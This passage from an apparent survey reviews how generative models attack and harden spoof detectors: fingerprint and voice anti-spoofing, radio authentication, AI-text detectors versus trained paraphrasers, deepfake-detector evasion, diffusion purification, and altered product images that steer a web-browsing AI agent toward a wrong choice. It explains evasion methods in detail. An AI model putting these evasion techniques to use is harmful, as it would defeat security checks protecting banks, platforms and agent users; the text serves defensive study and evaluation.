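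### Fingerprints in unfamiliar materials

Attackers can cast fake fingers in gelatin, wood glue, silicone and many other materials, and each leaves its own texture in the scanned image. A detector trained on some materials often misses spoofs made from others. In *Universal Material Translator*, Gajawada, Popli and colleagues (2019) copied the texture of a few spoofs in one material onto images of genuine fingerprints to make many more training examples. The detector improved on that material, but the method only helps a defender who already has samples of it.

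Chugh and Jain (2019), in *Fingerprint Spoof Generalization*, tried to prepare a detector for materials missing from its training data. Their generator takes images of two spoofs made from different known materials. A neural network encodes both images as features, and the generator rescales the first image's features to match the means and variances of the second's. It then decodes an equal mixture of the original and rescaled features. The resulting image keeps the ridges of the first spoof but has a texture between the two materials. Training the generator against a discriminator makes its images more realistic. Chugh and Jain hoped that unknown materials would often lie between known ones.

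To test this, they left out each of twelve spoof materials in turn, trained the generator and the detector on the other eleven, and set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 0.2% of genuine fingerprints. On average, the detector caught 75.2% of physical spoofs made from the missing material when trained without the generated images, and 91.8% when trained with them.

| Material left out | Caught without generated spoofs | Caught with generated spoofs |
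|---|---|---|
| Gelatin | 55% | 98% |
| Silicone | 68% | 99% |
| Printed paper | 55% | 80% |
| Play-Doh | 58% | 72% |
| Gold fingers | 88% | 89% |

The gains are very uneven. More than a quarter of the Play-Doh fingers still pass, and an attacker can choose Play-Doh. The 0.2% false-alarm rate is also a rough figure, because it corresponds to two of the 1,000 genuine images in the test.

The gain was smaller on LivDet 2017, a public competition dataset whose test spoofs are made from materials that do not appear in its training set. The detector caught 81% of spoofs instead of 73%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. When the scanner was also unfamiliar, training on generated images in that scanner's style raised the share caught from 21% to only 43%.

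If every generated image in the training set is a spoof, the detector can learn the shortcut of flagging the faint noise that the generator leaves behind. Chugh and Jain therefore used a second generator to make synthetic examples of genuine fingerprints, so that the noise appeared in both classes and the detector could not use it to tell them apart.

An earlier experiment by Engelsma and Jain probably had this problem. They trained several GANs on genuine fingerprints and reused the discriminators as spoof detectors, which caught only 49.8% of spoofs at a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. Chugh and Jain suggest that the discriminators learned many features of the generators' noise, which a gelatin finger doesn't have.

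### GANBA, which attacks a voice system and then defends it

A voice-biometric system usually has two parts. One compares the speaker's voice with the claimed person's, and the anti-spoofing part decides whether the speech is genuine or a spoof. Both must accept a recording before the system lets the caller in. An attacker who edits a spoof to hide its artefacts, the regular traces that give it away, must therefore keep the voice similar enough to the claimed person's to pass the comparison.

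Gomez-Alanis, Gonzalez-Lopez and Peinado (2022), in *GANBA*, built a generator that does this. It is a small network with five convolutional layers. Its input is the spectrogram of an existing spoof, either synthetic speech or a replayed recording, and its output is an altered spectrogram. Training minimises

L = L_spoof + β · L_speaker

L_spoof is small when the anti-spoofing network classifies the altered speech as genuine. L_speaker measures how far the edit moves the speaker's x-vector, a list of numbers that summarises the voice. The constant β, which balances the two terms, was 0.001.

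The whole biometric system is the discriminator, and training alternates between it and the generator. The anti-spoofing network learns from genuine and spoofed speech.

This version needs white-box access. In the black-box version, the attacker submits recordings to the target system and sees only whether it accepts or rejects them. The attacker uses these decisions as labels to train a surrogate of each part, and trains the generator against the surrogates.

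The test data came from the ASVspoof 2019 speech competition. For comparison, Gomez-Alanis and colleagues ran two standard attacks that also alter a spoof by following the gradient of the detector's score. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones. Both keep the change within a fixed limit, while the GANBA generator has no such limit.

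They then tried two defences: adversarial training on stored attacks of a single type, and the anti-spoofing network trained as GANBA's discriminator. The figures below are equal error rates for the complete system, which must accept genuine speakers and reject both impostors and spoofs.

| Defence | Attack | Error, synthetic speech | Error, replayed speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unaltered spoofs | 19.9% | 13.1% |
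| None | GANBA | 50.1% | 40.1% |
| Training on FGSM attacks | GANBA | 40.1% | 35.4% |
| Training on PGD attacks | GANBA | 38.4% | 34.3% |
| Training on GANBA attacks | GANBA | 19.7% | 12.5% |
| GANBA's discriminator | GANBA | 18.5% | 11.4% |

On synthetic speech, the attack left the undefended system no better than chance, although the attacker had seen only its yes-or-no outputs. Both defences based on GANBA brought the error back to slightly below its level before the attack. The system was still wrong almost one time in five on synthetic speech, which is far too often for a bank. The anti-spoofing network alone did much better, with an equal error rate of 4.8%, compared with 5.9% for the original network on unaltered spoofs.

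Reusing the discriminator worked here but not for fingerprints, probably because the discriminators had learned from different data. The fingerprint discriminators were trained only on genuine prints and synthetic imitations of them. GANBA's discriminator was also trained on recordings of actual spoofs, so it was an ordinary anti-spoofing network with additional training on generated ones.

The hardened detector, GANBA's discriminator, was also tested on some attacks it had not trained on. It held the error on synthetic speech to 17.7% against FGSM and 18.2% against PGD. But these attacks are weaker than GANBA, and the table shows that training a network on PGD attacks did not protect the system against GANBA, which doubled its error.

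Nobody trained a new generator against the hardened detector. The attacks in the last two rows came from a generator trained against a surrogate of the original system, so the low error rates show only that the defence stops an old attack. The generator's altered spectrograms also went directly into the networks, whereas a real replay attacker would have to play the sound through a loudspeaker.

Gomez-Alanis and colleagues also conclude that their discriminator is better at detecting unaltered spoofs. Their results don't quite support this. They compare the hardened system's error on FGSM-altered spoofs with the original system's error on unaltered ones, and report no test of the hardened system on unaltered spoofs. The conclusion may well be right, but the altered spoofs could have been easier to catch because FGSM left traces in them. Tests on other speech databases, which they list as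 future work, would better show how far the improvement extends.

### Radio receivers

In radio, researchers have recently used GANs more to test defences than to train them. In *Adversarial-Resilient RF Fingerprinting*, Dhakal, Shekhar and Niure Kandel (2025) trained a convolutional neural network (CNN) to recognise seven radios by small flaws in their hardware. For each signal, the network gives seven probabilities, one for each radio, and the system flags the signal as rogue if the highest is below about 0.2. They also trained a GAN to imitate the seven radios, but they used its fakes only in the final test and trained the detector on genuine signals alone.

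The system accepted 97.6% of genuine signals and caught 96.7% of rogue ones. The rogue signals included 3,984 from two real radios and 1,000 from the GAN, and the paper gives only the combined result. About 164 rogue signals got through, so the spoof acceptance rate for GAN signals could be anywhere from zero, if none of the 164 came from the GAN, to 16%, if all of them did.

The GAN was also a fairly weak test of the detector, because it trained against its own discriminator rather than the detector. It learned from the pooled signals of all seven radios, so some of its fakes may have resembled a blend of several, which the detector would reject for matching none of them well. If the network gave all seven radios equal probability, each would get about 0.14, and an attacker who could raise any one of them above 0.2 would be accepted.

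Dhakal and colleagues describe an earlier system, RFAL, that reused a GAN's discriminator to detect rogue radios. All the rogue signals in that work came from the GAN's own generator, which the discriminator had trained against, so the good results are little evidence of how well RFAL would detect an attacker's real radio.

*Adversarially Robust MIMO Physical Layer Authentication for Non-Stationary Channels* (Khandan Boroujeni, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated attack on a receiver that identifies a transmitter by how the channel, the path through the air, distorts its signal. This distortion changes as people and objects move. The attacker uses a GAN to imitate the genuine channel and retrains it as the channel changes, but not in response to the detector.

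The receiver condenses each channel measurement into 16 numbers and updates its estimate of whether the sender is genuine. It accepts or rejects the sender once the evidence is strong enough, and otherwise waits for another measurement. A model with one state for the genuine sender and one for the attacker had an AUROC of 0.93, which fell to 0.91 when an obstacle could block the direct path. Adding a third state, for a genuine sender behind an obstacle, raised the AUROC to 0.97. When the receiver also kept a running average of what the genuine channel looked like, the AUROC came close to 1.

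These versions differ in how the receiver follows the channel, so the comparison shows the value of a better channel model but doesn't isolate any benefit from training on generated fakes. The running average could be a weakness, because in the published algorithm the receiver updates it with every measurement before deciding who sent the signal. If each new measurement had a weight of 10%, ten spoofed measurements in a row would move the average 65% of the way towards the attacker's signal. An attacker who knew this could start close to the genuine channel and drift away slowly.

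*Generative AI for Physical-Layer Authentication*, a 2025 survey by Meng, Cheng and colleagues, credits GANs with an "inherent defensive advantage" because their training is adversarial. The two radio experiments don't show this, since neither compares a detector trained on generated spoofs with the same detector trained without them. The survey makes a stronger case for using generators to supply additional examples of genuine signals. Researchers have done this for satellite signals under different conditions, which helps a detector learn what to accept.

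### A text detector that trains against a paraphraser

Many text detectors fail when a language model rewords the text. *RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) addresses this by training a detector and a paraphraser together. The researchers took 160,000 human-written web documents and had a language model continue the opening of each. The paraphraser rewrites these continuations, and the detector learns to distinguish the human texts from both the original and the reworded continuations.

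The gradient that trains a GAN's generator can't easily pass through a choice between words, so RADAR trains its paraphraser with reinforcement learning. The reward is the detector's estimate of how likely a text is to be human-written, and training makes rewordings with high rewards more likely. Because there are two machine texts for every human one, the detector's training gives each machine text half the weight of a human text.

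Hu and colleagues tested RADAR on text from eight language models. They paraphrased the text with RADAR's own paraphraser and with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was not used in training. The table shows average AUROCs.

| Detector | Original machine text | Reworded by RADAR's paraphraser | Reworded by GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |
| Log rank | 0.904 | 0.209 | 0.426 |
| DetectGPT | 0.867 | 0.159 | 0.434 |
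| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |
| Entropy | 0.472 | 0.820 | 0.651 |

RADAR did best against the paraphraser it was trained with, but it still outperformed the other detectors by a wide margin against the unfamiliar one. The gap between the two was largest for essays by non-native English speakers, where its score fell from 0.932 to 0.763. On machine text that had not been paraphrased, RADAR was slightly worse than the best older detectors. This shortfall might be avoidable, because in one test giving machine text more weight improved results on both original and paraphrased text.

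The AUROC is a poor guide to how RADAR performs when false accusations must be rare. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, set RADAR's threshold so that it flagged 1% of unaltered human texts. It then caught only 24% of machine texts, and 21% after DIPPER, a widely used paraphraser, had reworded them. As Hu and colleagues had found, paraphrasing lowered detection only slightly, but detection was already low. The detection rate depends strongly on the permitted false-alarm rate. *DAMAGE* (2025) reports that RADAR caught about 62% of paraphrased academic texts when it was allowed to wrongly flag 5% of human ones. At a threshold of 0.5, RADAR would flag about 3.5% of human texts, according to *RAID* (2024), a large benchmark for such detectors.

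RADAR does much worse on short texts. At the threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts, it flagged 61% of the human texts that Shill and Nandi had cut to 50 words. It also caught 74% of machine texts of that length, which would look like an improvement if the human texts weren't checked.

RADAR also seems to have learned to detect rewording more than machine authorship, because only machine text is reworded in its training. Shill and Nandi translated texts into another language and back. When they did this only to machine texts, RADAR's AUROC rose from 0.921 to 0.956. When they did it to human texts as well, the AUROC fell to 0.554, and RADAR flagged 37% of the human texts.

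The fingerprint researchers had avoided the equivalent problem by adding synthetic prints labelled as genuine. A text detector could likewise train on reworded human text labelled as human, but its developers would have to decide what counts as a fake. Hu and colleagues label a human text as machine-written once a language model has reworded it. A school that allows students to use translation or grammar tools would want that text labelled as human.

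RADAR's method also needs plenty of data. In *Fight Poison with Poison*, Duan, Zhou and Li (2026) trained several kinds of detector on small labelled datasets. In one test with a few dozen examples, RADAR classified only 60% to 70% of unaltered texts correctly, and its accuracy fell close to chance when a language model rewrote the texts to sound more human. Duan and colleagues explain that adding generated attacks to so little data can make training unstable and lower accuracy on unaltered text. The attacker can produce any number of texts labelled "machine", while the supply of human text stays the same.

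Their own system gives the generated attacks less weight and adds a second training objective that compares each text with its rewritten version. Four attacks fooled it 10% of the time on average, 3.7 percentage points less than they fooled the best earlier detector. Like RADAR, it labels every rewritten human text as machine-written, so it may learn the same shortcut.

### What the same generator gives each side

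These generators differ in how directly an attacker could use their output. The fingerprint generator produces small square images, so an attacker would need to make a physical finger with the right texture or feed the images into the system behind the sensor. GANBA's spectrograms are closer to a usable attack, but the attacker still has to turn them into sound or bypass the microphone. RADAR's paraphraser produces finished text that anyone can submit.

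That paraphraser also shows how a generator can protect one defender and harm others. RADAR, which trained with it, detects its output better than it detects ordinary machine text. On the same output, the AUROC of log rank and DetectGPT falls far below 0.5, which means they usually rate the reworded machine text as more human than real human writing. Hu and colleagues also found that joint training made the paraphraser better at paraphrasing. GPT-3.5-Turbo preferred its rewordings to those of the model it started from, and the rewordings scored higher on a standard measure of paraphrase quality.

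The two sides need different things to use a generator:

| Case | What the attacker needs | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | The target's print and one material that the detector misses | Thousands of genuine prints, and spoofs in many materials |
| GANBA | Spoofs that already sound like the target, and the system's yes-or-no answers | Genuine and spoofed speech from many speakers |
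| Simulated radio channel | Measurements of the path between the genuine transmitter and the receiver | Measurements that the receiver makes anyway |
| RADAR | A paraphraser | A large and varied collection of human writing |

The defender usually needs more data than the attacker, because the detector has to recognise many kinds of fake without rejecting genuine users, while the attacker needs only one fake that works. However, the defender has better access to the detector, and can compute gradients through it or query it without limit.

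Radio is an exception to this pattern. The simulation gives the attacker samples of the genuine channel as measured at the receiver, but a real attacker in a different location would measure a different path.

Keeping a detector's design secret may not weaken an attacker much. In the black-box test of GANBA on synthetic speech, the attacker's surrogate was a different type of neural network from the target. The attack still raised the system's error to 50.1%, only 3.4 percentage points less than with a surrogate of the same type. Limiting queries would probably help more, since the surrogate is trained on the target's outputs. A bank can lock an account after a few failed calls, but a public website that checks essays has much less reason to limit use.

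### Whether to publish generators and spoof data

GANBA's results are a good argument for sharing strong attacks. After training on two textbook attacks, the voice system still had an error of around 40% against GANBA, so a defender who had only those attacks would have thought the system was safer than it was. Publishing also lets other people check a defence. Shill and Nandi found RADAR's false alarms because they could run the detector on public collections of text.

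Keeping the generators secret would not delay a capable attacker for long, either. Chugh and Jain trained their fingerprint generator in under two hours on one consumer graphics card. RADAR started from two publicly available language models and needed two graphics processors.

But an attacker can use a generator the day it is published, while a defender may take months to collect data, retrain a detector and check its false alarms. Many detectors will never be updated. An attacker can also learn from public spoof collections what detectors have probably trained on, and therefore which materials or methods to avoid. Collections of genuine voices and fingerprints add another risk, because people can't easily replace theirs if the data leaks.

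Attackers may also train against published text detectors. *DAMAGE* describes training a new rewriting model against the paper's own detector. Each training pair consisted of a machine-written text and a reworded version that the detector had mistaken for human writing. Anyone who can query a detector often enough could collect such pairs.

The case for publication is strongest for fingerprints, where generated images help train a detector but can't fool a scanner by themselves, and weakest for paraphrasers, which are ready to use and make detectors that haven't trained on them less accurate. A compromise would be to release a sample of generated spoofs to everyone and the generator only to people who build detectors. In the GANBA experiment, training on stored attacks left the error only about one percentage point higher than using the jointly trained discriminator, so defenders might lose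 little by working from a fixed collection. But they couldn't train the generator against their new detector, which is the first thing an adaptive attacker would try.

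## Tests by attackers who know the defence

The GANBA experiment tested the hardened voice detector only on fakes designed before the detector existed. A real attacker can study a deployed detector for months before choosing an attack, an advantage that tests with old attacks leave out.

Adaptive tests of detectors and purifiers have nearly always produced higher error rates than the original evaluations. The increase varies greatly, partly because some defences are better and partly because some testers attacked them poorly.

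### What a sound test requires

A robustness figure means little unless the tester says what the attacker had access to, and the usual labels are ambiguous. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), a study of image compression as a defence, uses "grey-box" for an attacker who knows about the defence and can run it, but cannot compute gradients through it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same word for an attacker who knows the model behind the defence but not the defence itself, and so cannot adapt the attack to it.

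If the defence is random, testers have to average the gradient over several runs, a method called expectation over transformation. A purifier that adds fresh noise to every input, for example, gives a slightly different gradient each time, and an attack that follows a single one may fail. Averaging 20 runs reduces the random error in the gradient by a factor of about 4.5.

Randomness in a purifier can distort an attack's score. Suppose a purifier causes a wrong answer on a certain image 2% of the time by chance. A tester who tries 100 versions of the image and counts the first wrong answer as a successful attack will report success 87% of the time. One lucky purification can also make a successful attack look like a failure.

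The gradients also have to be useful to the attacker. JPEG compression rounds numbers, so a tiny change to the image usually leaves the output unchanged and the gradient is zero. An attack that follows this gradient will fail even if many successful fakes exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. They get around it by computing the gradient through a smooth approximation of the defence and checking the result on the real defence.

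Stronger attacks should do more damage, so *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends checking that attacks succeed more often when they may change the input more, and that white-box attacks beat black-box ones. If either check fails, the attack is probably flawed. Even a test that passes both gives only an upper bound on a defence's accuracy under attack, because someone may later find a better attack.

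### An early result on synthetic images

Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, tested a detector that was trained on images from one generator but recognised images from many others, with an AUROC of 0.95. With full access to the detector, they lowered its AUROC to 0.0005 by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change too small to see. With no access to it, they developed the attack on their own surrogate detector and still lowered the AUROC to 0.22.

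Another of their white-box attacks changed the generator's input instead of the finished image, and lowered the AUROC to 0.17. A defence that looks for signs of editing would find none in such an image.

If a detector's AUROC is near zero, reversing its verdicts would work only until the attacker noticed and went back to unaltered fakes, which the reversed detector would accept.

### Filters for synthetic voices

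*Malafide*, by Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023), applies this kind of test to speech. The attacker tunes a single audio filter in advance to hide the artefacts of one speech generator from one detector. The same filter works on any sentence and any speaker, and is fast enough to use during a phone call. Like GANBA's edits, it must leave the voice recognisable.

The researchers tuned the filters on half of the fake recordings in the ASVspoof 2019 test data and tested them on the other half. They used three detectors: RawNet2, its successor AASIST, and one built on a large speech model trained on unlabelled recordings (self-supervised learning). The table gives equal error rates for the most damaging of seven filter lengths in each case.

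| Detector used to tune the filter | Error of AASIST | Error of RawNet2 | Error of self-supervised detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.7% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| AASIST | 13.9% | 23.9% | 3.6% |
| RawNet2 | 2.4% | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| Self-supervised | 0.2% | 12.0% | 12.3% |

With white-box access, the attack raised every detector's error at least sixfold. It was much less reliable against detectors it had not been tuned on. RawNet2 was vulnerable to every filter, while the self-supervised detector largely resisted filters tuned on RawNet2 or AASIST. Filters tuned on the self-supervised detector made fakes easier for AASIST to catch.

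The RawNet2 column also fails one of the checks described above. A filter tuned on AASIST raised RawNet2's error more than the filter tuned on RawNet2 itself. The white-box attack therefore had not found the best available filter, and RawNet2's worst-case error must be higher than 22.0%.

Here too, the equal error rate makes the defence look better than it is, because it is calculated as if the defender had reset the threshold after seeing the attack and rejected more genuine speakers as a result. A bank that kept AASIST's original threshold would still reject about 0.7% of genuine callers, but it would accept more than 13.9% of the filtered fakes.

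When Panariello and colleagues combined each detector with a speaker-verification system, the white-box attack raised the error from 1.2% to 11.2% with AASIST, but only from 1.5% to 1.6% with the more complex self-supervised detector. They suggest that fooling the self-supervised detector requires so much distortion that the voice no longer matches the claimed speaker's, so speaker verification rejects it.

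In *Malacopula*, Todisco, Panariello and colleagues (2024) attacked speaker verification with a filter that makes a synthetic voice score as more similar to the target's. They tuned the filter on one verification system, used a second to choose the best version, and tested it on a third, whose error also rose. But the filter left its own traces in the speech, and the spoofing detector AASIST caught filtered fakes more easily than unfiltered ones for 11 of the 13 speech generators. An automatic measure of speech quality also fell, from around 3 or 4 out of 5 to between 1 and 2.

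This is reassuring about Malacopula but shows little about AASIST, because the filter was trained without regard to any spoofing detector. GANBA's generator trained against both halves of the system at once and defeated them together. Todisco and colleagues also caution that their clean laboratory recordings may have made detection easier, since the distortion resembles the background and channel noise of real calls. ASVspoof 5 later included both filters among its attacks.

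### Deepfake detectors in 2026

More recently, attackers have tried to fool many detectors at once, hoping that whatever fools them all will also fool one they have never seen. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) made 1,002 synthetic face images for a competition and altered them to evade 12 detectors to which they had full access. They changed no colour value by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The images evaded 11 of the 12 detectors at least 96% of the time and the twelfth 83% of the time. They also evaded five groups of detectors not used in the attack, each at least 89% of the time.

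In the competition itself, the images evaded the organisers' detectors 90% of the time, but other teams' detectors only 57.6% of the time. The other teams' detectors may have been more unusual, or they may have flagged more images of every kind. An evasion rate does not measure false alarms, and Kim and colleagues' own detector lost points for flagging too many genuine photographs.

Cropping the image to the face before analysis also spoiled many of the alterations, because they depended on the whole picture. The researchers couldn't make images that evaded detection both whole and cropped within the same limit on pixel changes. Checking several crops of an image would therefore be an easy way to hinder the attack, at least until attackers are willing to make larger changes.

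Kim and colleagues then tried using purification to expose altered images. They ran a detector on each image before and after applying a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The filter hardly changes an ordinary image's score but can undo a carefully tuned alteration, so a large change in score suggests that the image was altered. With a detector called EFFORT, the change in score separated altered from unaltered images with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.98, depending on the source of the alterations. It was less broadly useful with five other detectors built on the same vision model.

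The signal collapsed after the images went through JPEG compression at quality 70. Anyone can compress an image before posting it, and many websites do so automatically. An attacker who knew about the check could also look for alterations that survive the median filter.

*ARMOR++*, by Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026), automates the attacker's choices. A vision-language model describes the image and marks regions where changes may be most effective. A language model then chooses among five existing attack methods, adjusts their settings and combines the results, guided by the scores of three surrogate detectors. The surrogates are all convolutional networks, which build their output from small patches of the image, while the targets are transformers, which compare distant parts of it. Attacks often fail to transfer between these two types.

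The system does not query a target until the image is final. It still fooled the targets significantly more often than its predecessor, ARMOR, and a standard set of automated attacks, on both low-quality and high-quality images. Because the study compares attacks, it provides stronger evidence that attacks are transferring better between different types of detector than it does about how a commercial detector would perform.

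### Secrecy and query limits

These results are mixed on whether a defender should keep a detector secret. Secrecy would have protected the self-supervised voice detector and AASIST from most of the damage, but it would not have protected RawNet2 at all. It seems to have helped the other teams in the image competition more than the organisers, and it made little difference in GANBA's black-box test.

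The defender usually can't tell in advance which case applies. Many detectors start from the same few public models and learn from the same public data, so an attacker's surrogates may resemble a secret detector more than its owner thinks. Unusual training data or an unusual architecture may protect a detector better than secrecy does, though an attacker with more surrogates can cover more designs.

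Limits on queries stop query-based attacks, which learn from a target's answers, but not transfer attacks, which need no queries to the target. According to Korgialas and colleagues, query-based attacks need hundreds to thousands of queries, far more than a bank's lockout would allow.

A query limit deprives the transfer attacker of feedback. This matters to someone who has cloned a customer's voice, because they must call the bank without knowing whether the fake will pass, and a failure may alert the bank. It matters less to someone posting thousands of synthetic images, who loses nothing when the detector removes 42% of them. In either case, the defender should measure the white-box error first and not rely on secrecy, because a leak or a better surrogate can quickly remove any benefit it provides.

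### Defense-GAN and projection onto a generator's range

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) proposed an early form of purification in *Defense-GAN*. The defender first trains a GAN on genuine images. When an image x arrives, the defence searches for the noise vector z whose generated image is closest to it:

z* = argmin_z ‖G(z) − x‖²

The search starts from several random vectors, improves each by gradient descent and keeps the best one, z*. The classifier then receives G(z*) instead of x.

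The range of G is the set of all images it can produce. If G has learned only genuine-looking images, its range should contain nothing like an attacker's fine pattern of pixel changes, so replacing x with the nearest image in the range should remove the pattern. This works only if the range contains a good copy of every genuine input and the classifier is right about everything in the range. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, note that the limited capacity of GANs often undermined early purifiers of this type.

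*Obfuscated Gradients* attacked the other requirement by finding images of handwritten digits, inside the generator's range, that the classifier misread. A perfect projection would return such an image unchanged, so in principle Defense-GAN offers no protection against it. In practice, the search for a projection is imperfect. Its errors happened to hinder the attack, which partly explains why the defence kept an accuracy of 55%.

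### DiffPure and purification by noise

Nie and colleagues (2022) replaced the GAN with a diffusion model in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. Their method, DiffPure, doesn't search for a matching image. It adds random noise to the input and then has the diffusion model remove it. If x is the original image, δ the attacker's change and ε random Gaussian noise, the noisy image is

√σ · (x + δ) + √(1 − σ) · ε

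where σ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the defence adds more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps and produces a clean-looking image, which goes to the classifier. The defender chooses σ. With too little noise the attack survives, and with too much the model may reconstruct a cat as a dog.

DiffPure might add the noise from the first 100 steps of a common 1,000-step schedule. If colour values run from −1 to 1, this noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. An attacker limited to 8 of 255 levels can shift each value by only about 0.06, so the noise hides the change in any single pixel.

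The noise that DiffPure adds does not hide the attacker's change across the whole image. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and the attacker can choose all the changes to work together. To someone who knew the original image and the attacker's pattern, the combined change would stand about ten standard deviations above the noise. Dai and colleagues also point out that the attacker's change can persist in the noisy image. DiffPure's protection therefore depends largely on how the denoising steps treat what remains of that change.

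### How the claimed robustness fell

DiffPure's first evaluation reported that a classifier kept 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the test used AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, with an estimated gradient. Several groups have since repeated the test with better gradients.

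The main difficulty is memory. Computing the gradient through dozens or hundreds of denoising steps normally requires storing every intermediate result, and these can exceed a graphics card's memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which avoids the storage by solving a second equation backwards through the process. The method is exact in theory, but its accuracy in practice depends on a numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed the gradient through a shortened purifier that removes the same total noise in fewer steps.

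Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, obtained the exact gradient by recomputing each of the purifier's steps when they needed it. This roughly doubles the running time, but memory use stays constant however many steps the purifier takes.

| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | How the attack obtained its gradient | Accuracy under attack |
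|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | Adjoint method | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | Purifier treated as if it changed nothing | 81.5% |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint method | 74.4% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened purifier | 46.8% |
| Du and colleagues | Purifier treated as if it changed nothing | 86.1% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | 42.8% |

Every attack could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 levels. The attacks that treated the purifier as if it changed nothing were the least successful, although many earlier papers had used them as their strongest test. This shortcut works fairly well for JPEG compression or light blurring, because the output is close to the input. A diffusion purifier substantially changes even a clean image, so the shortcut points the attack in the wrong direction.

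Other purifiers lost more accuracy. Lee and Kim reduced the accuracy of GDMP, which also uses a diffusion model, from 75.6% to 24.1%. Du and colleagues tested a purifier that takes 1,500 small random steps towards more probable images. Exact gradients lowered its accuracy from a reported 54.9% to 6.1%. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, DiffPure's accuracy with one common classifier fell from a reported 40.9% to 22%, although the new test used only 100 images.

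*DiffAttack* (2023) names two technical obstacles besides memory: the purifier's randomness, and gradients that shrink towards zero or grow uncontrollably as they pass back through many steps. Results also depend on the choice of attack. With the same shortened purifier, Lee and Kim found that DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, but 46.8% under a simpler attack that averages over the randomness. *ADBM* (2024) judged that even the improved tests of that time were insufficient, because the shortened purifier does not give the full gradient and testing a random defence requires enough attack steps and samples.

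Some of the corrections favour the defence. *DiffAttack* had reported lowering DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9%. When Du and colleagues ran the DiffAttack code and averaged the classifier's answers over 50 purifications of each image, the accuracy was 61.6%. They say earlier tests could overstate the attack's success by counting the first version that happened to fool the classifier.

Whether that counts as an error depends on the setting. If a website purifies each upload afresh and lets a user try a hundred times, an attacker can benefit from such luck. A random purifier therefore needs either a limit on attempts or an average over many purifications, which takes more computing time.

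Even the 42.8% figure, which comes from 510 images, is uncertain. In a smaller test by Du and colleagues, three runs on the same 60 images gave between 55% and 58%. The runs agree closely because they used the same images, and their difference from 42.8% shows how much the choice of images can affect the result.

### What recent tests leave standing

An accuracy of 42.8% is still far better than no defence, since an ordinary attack on an unprotected classifier often succeeds every time. But the figure applies only to attackers who change each pixel by no more than a small amount. According to *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026), an attack called DiffBreak showed that standard diffusion purification can collapse against smooth changes that are spread over larger areas and limited by how visible they are to people.

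Wesego and Rooshenas's purifier, TARO, belongs to a newer group that adjusts the image directly, step by step, to make it more probable under the diffusion model. It combines estimates made at high noise, which keep only the broad structure, with estimates at low noise, which restore detail. TARO improved on earlier purifiers under several adaptive attacks, though it was less effective against smoother, more widely spread changes. Wesego and Rooshenas also warn that an attack that ignores part of the gradient inside this adjustment loop can make such a purifier look far more robust than it is. The first tests of DiffPure had the same problem.

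Räber and colleagues found that a different feature, realistic detail, seems to help. They compared image-compression models that produce a blurred but faithful picture against models that invent realistic detail, such as a plausible texture for leaves. When attackers could change each pixel value by at most 4 of 255 levels, the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet was 39.0% with a model called MRIC in its realistic setting, 26.7% with MRIC in its plain setting, and 5.2% with JPEG. They argue that realistic detail covers up the attacker's pattern and keeps the image within the range of those the classifier was trained on.

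To check for gradient masking, they trained a separate network to imitate each compression model and computed gradients through that network. They concluded that masking did not explain the advantage. However, their attacks were fairly short, normally 10 steps where Du and colleagues took 50 or 100, and they ran only one type of attack on MRIC. The advantage also shrinks quickly, and with changes of up to 16 levels the realistic setting kept 6.4%.

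Hiding the purifier gives little protection if a public one resembles it. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) designed attacks against one simple diffusion purifier and tried them unchanged on eight others. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average, and 64% of the time against DiffPure. An attack not designed to counter purification succeeded against DiffPure only 6% of the time.

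The attacks' success depended heavily on which purifier the attacker practised against. Attacks designed against a simple blurring filter fooled DiffPure only 7% of the time. Wang and colleagues explain that a weak purifier leaves the attacker many sensitive pixels to exploit, most of which a stronger purifier later smooths away. The attacker also knew the exact classifier behind the purifier. A defender who kept both parts secret would probably do better, but many systems use a public classifier.

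### Purifying what a web agent sees

Lin and colleagues tested purification on AI agents that read web pages. The agent, built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, sees a shop page with five products and must choose the one it was asked for. The attacker controls the photograph of one wrong product and alters it to make the agent choose that product. Each colour value may change by up to 64 of 255 levels. Changes of this size are easy to see, but people could still recognise the products.

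The purifiers work on small overlapping tiles at the page's full resolution. Shrinking the input to the size the diffusion model was trained on, as earlier purifiers did, would make small print unreadable. In a separate test with questions about text in photographs, shrinking lowered the agent's accuracy by 35.7 percentage points even without an attack, while the same purifier at full resolution lowered it by 4.0 points.

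The main test used 60 attacked pages. Both attackers knew the agent's model, but only the adaptive attacker knew the defence and could compute gradients through it.

| Cleaning method | Accuracy lost on unaltered pages (points) | Accuracy, defence unknown to attacker | Accuracy, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
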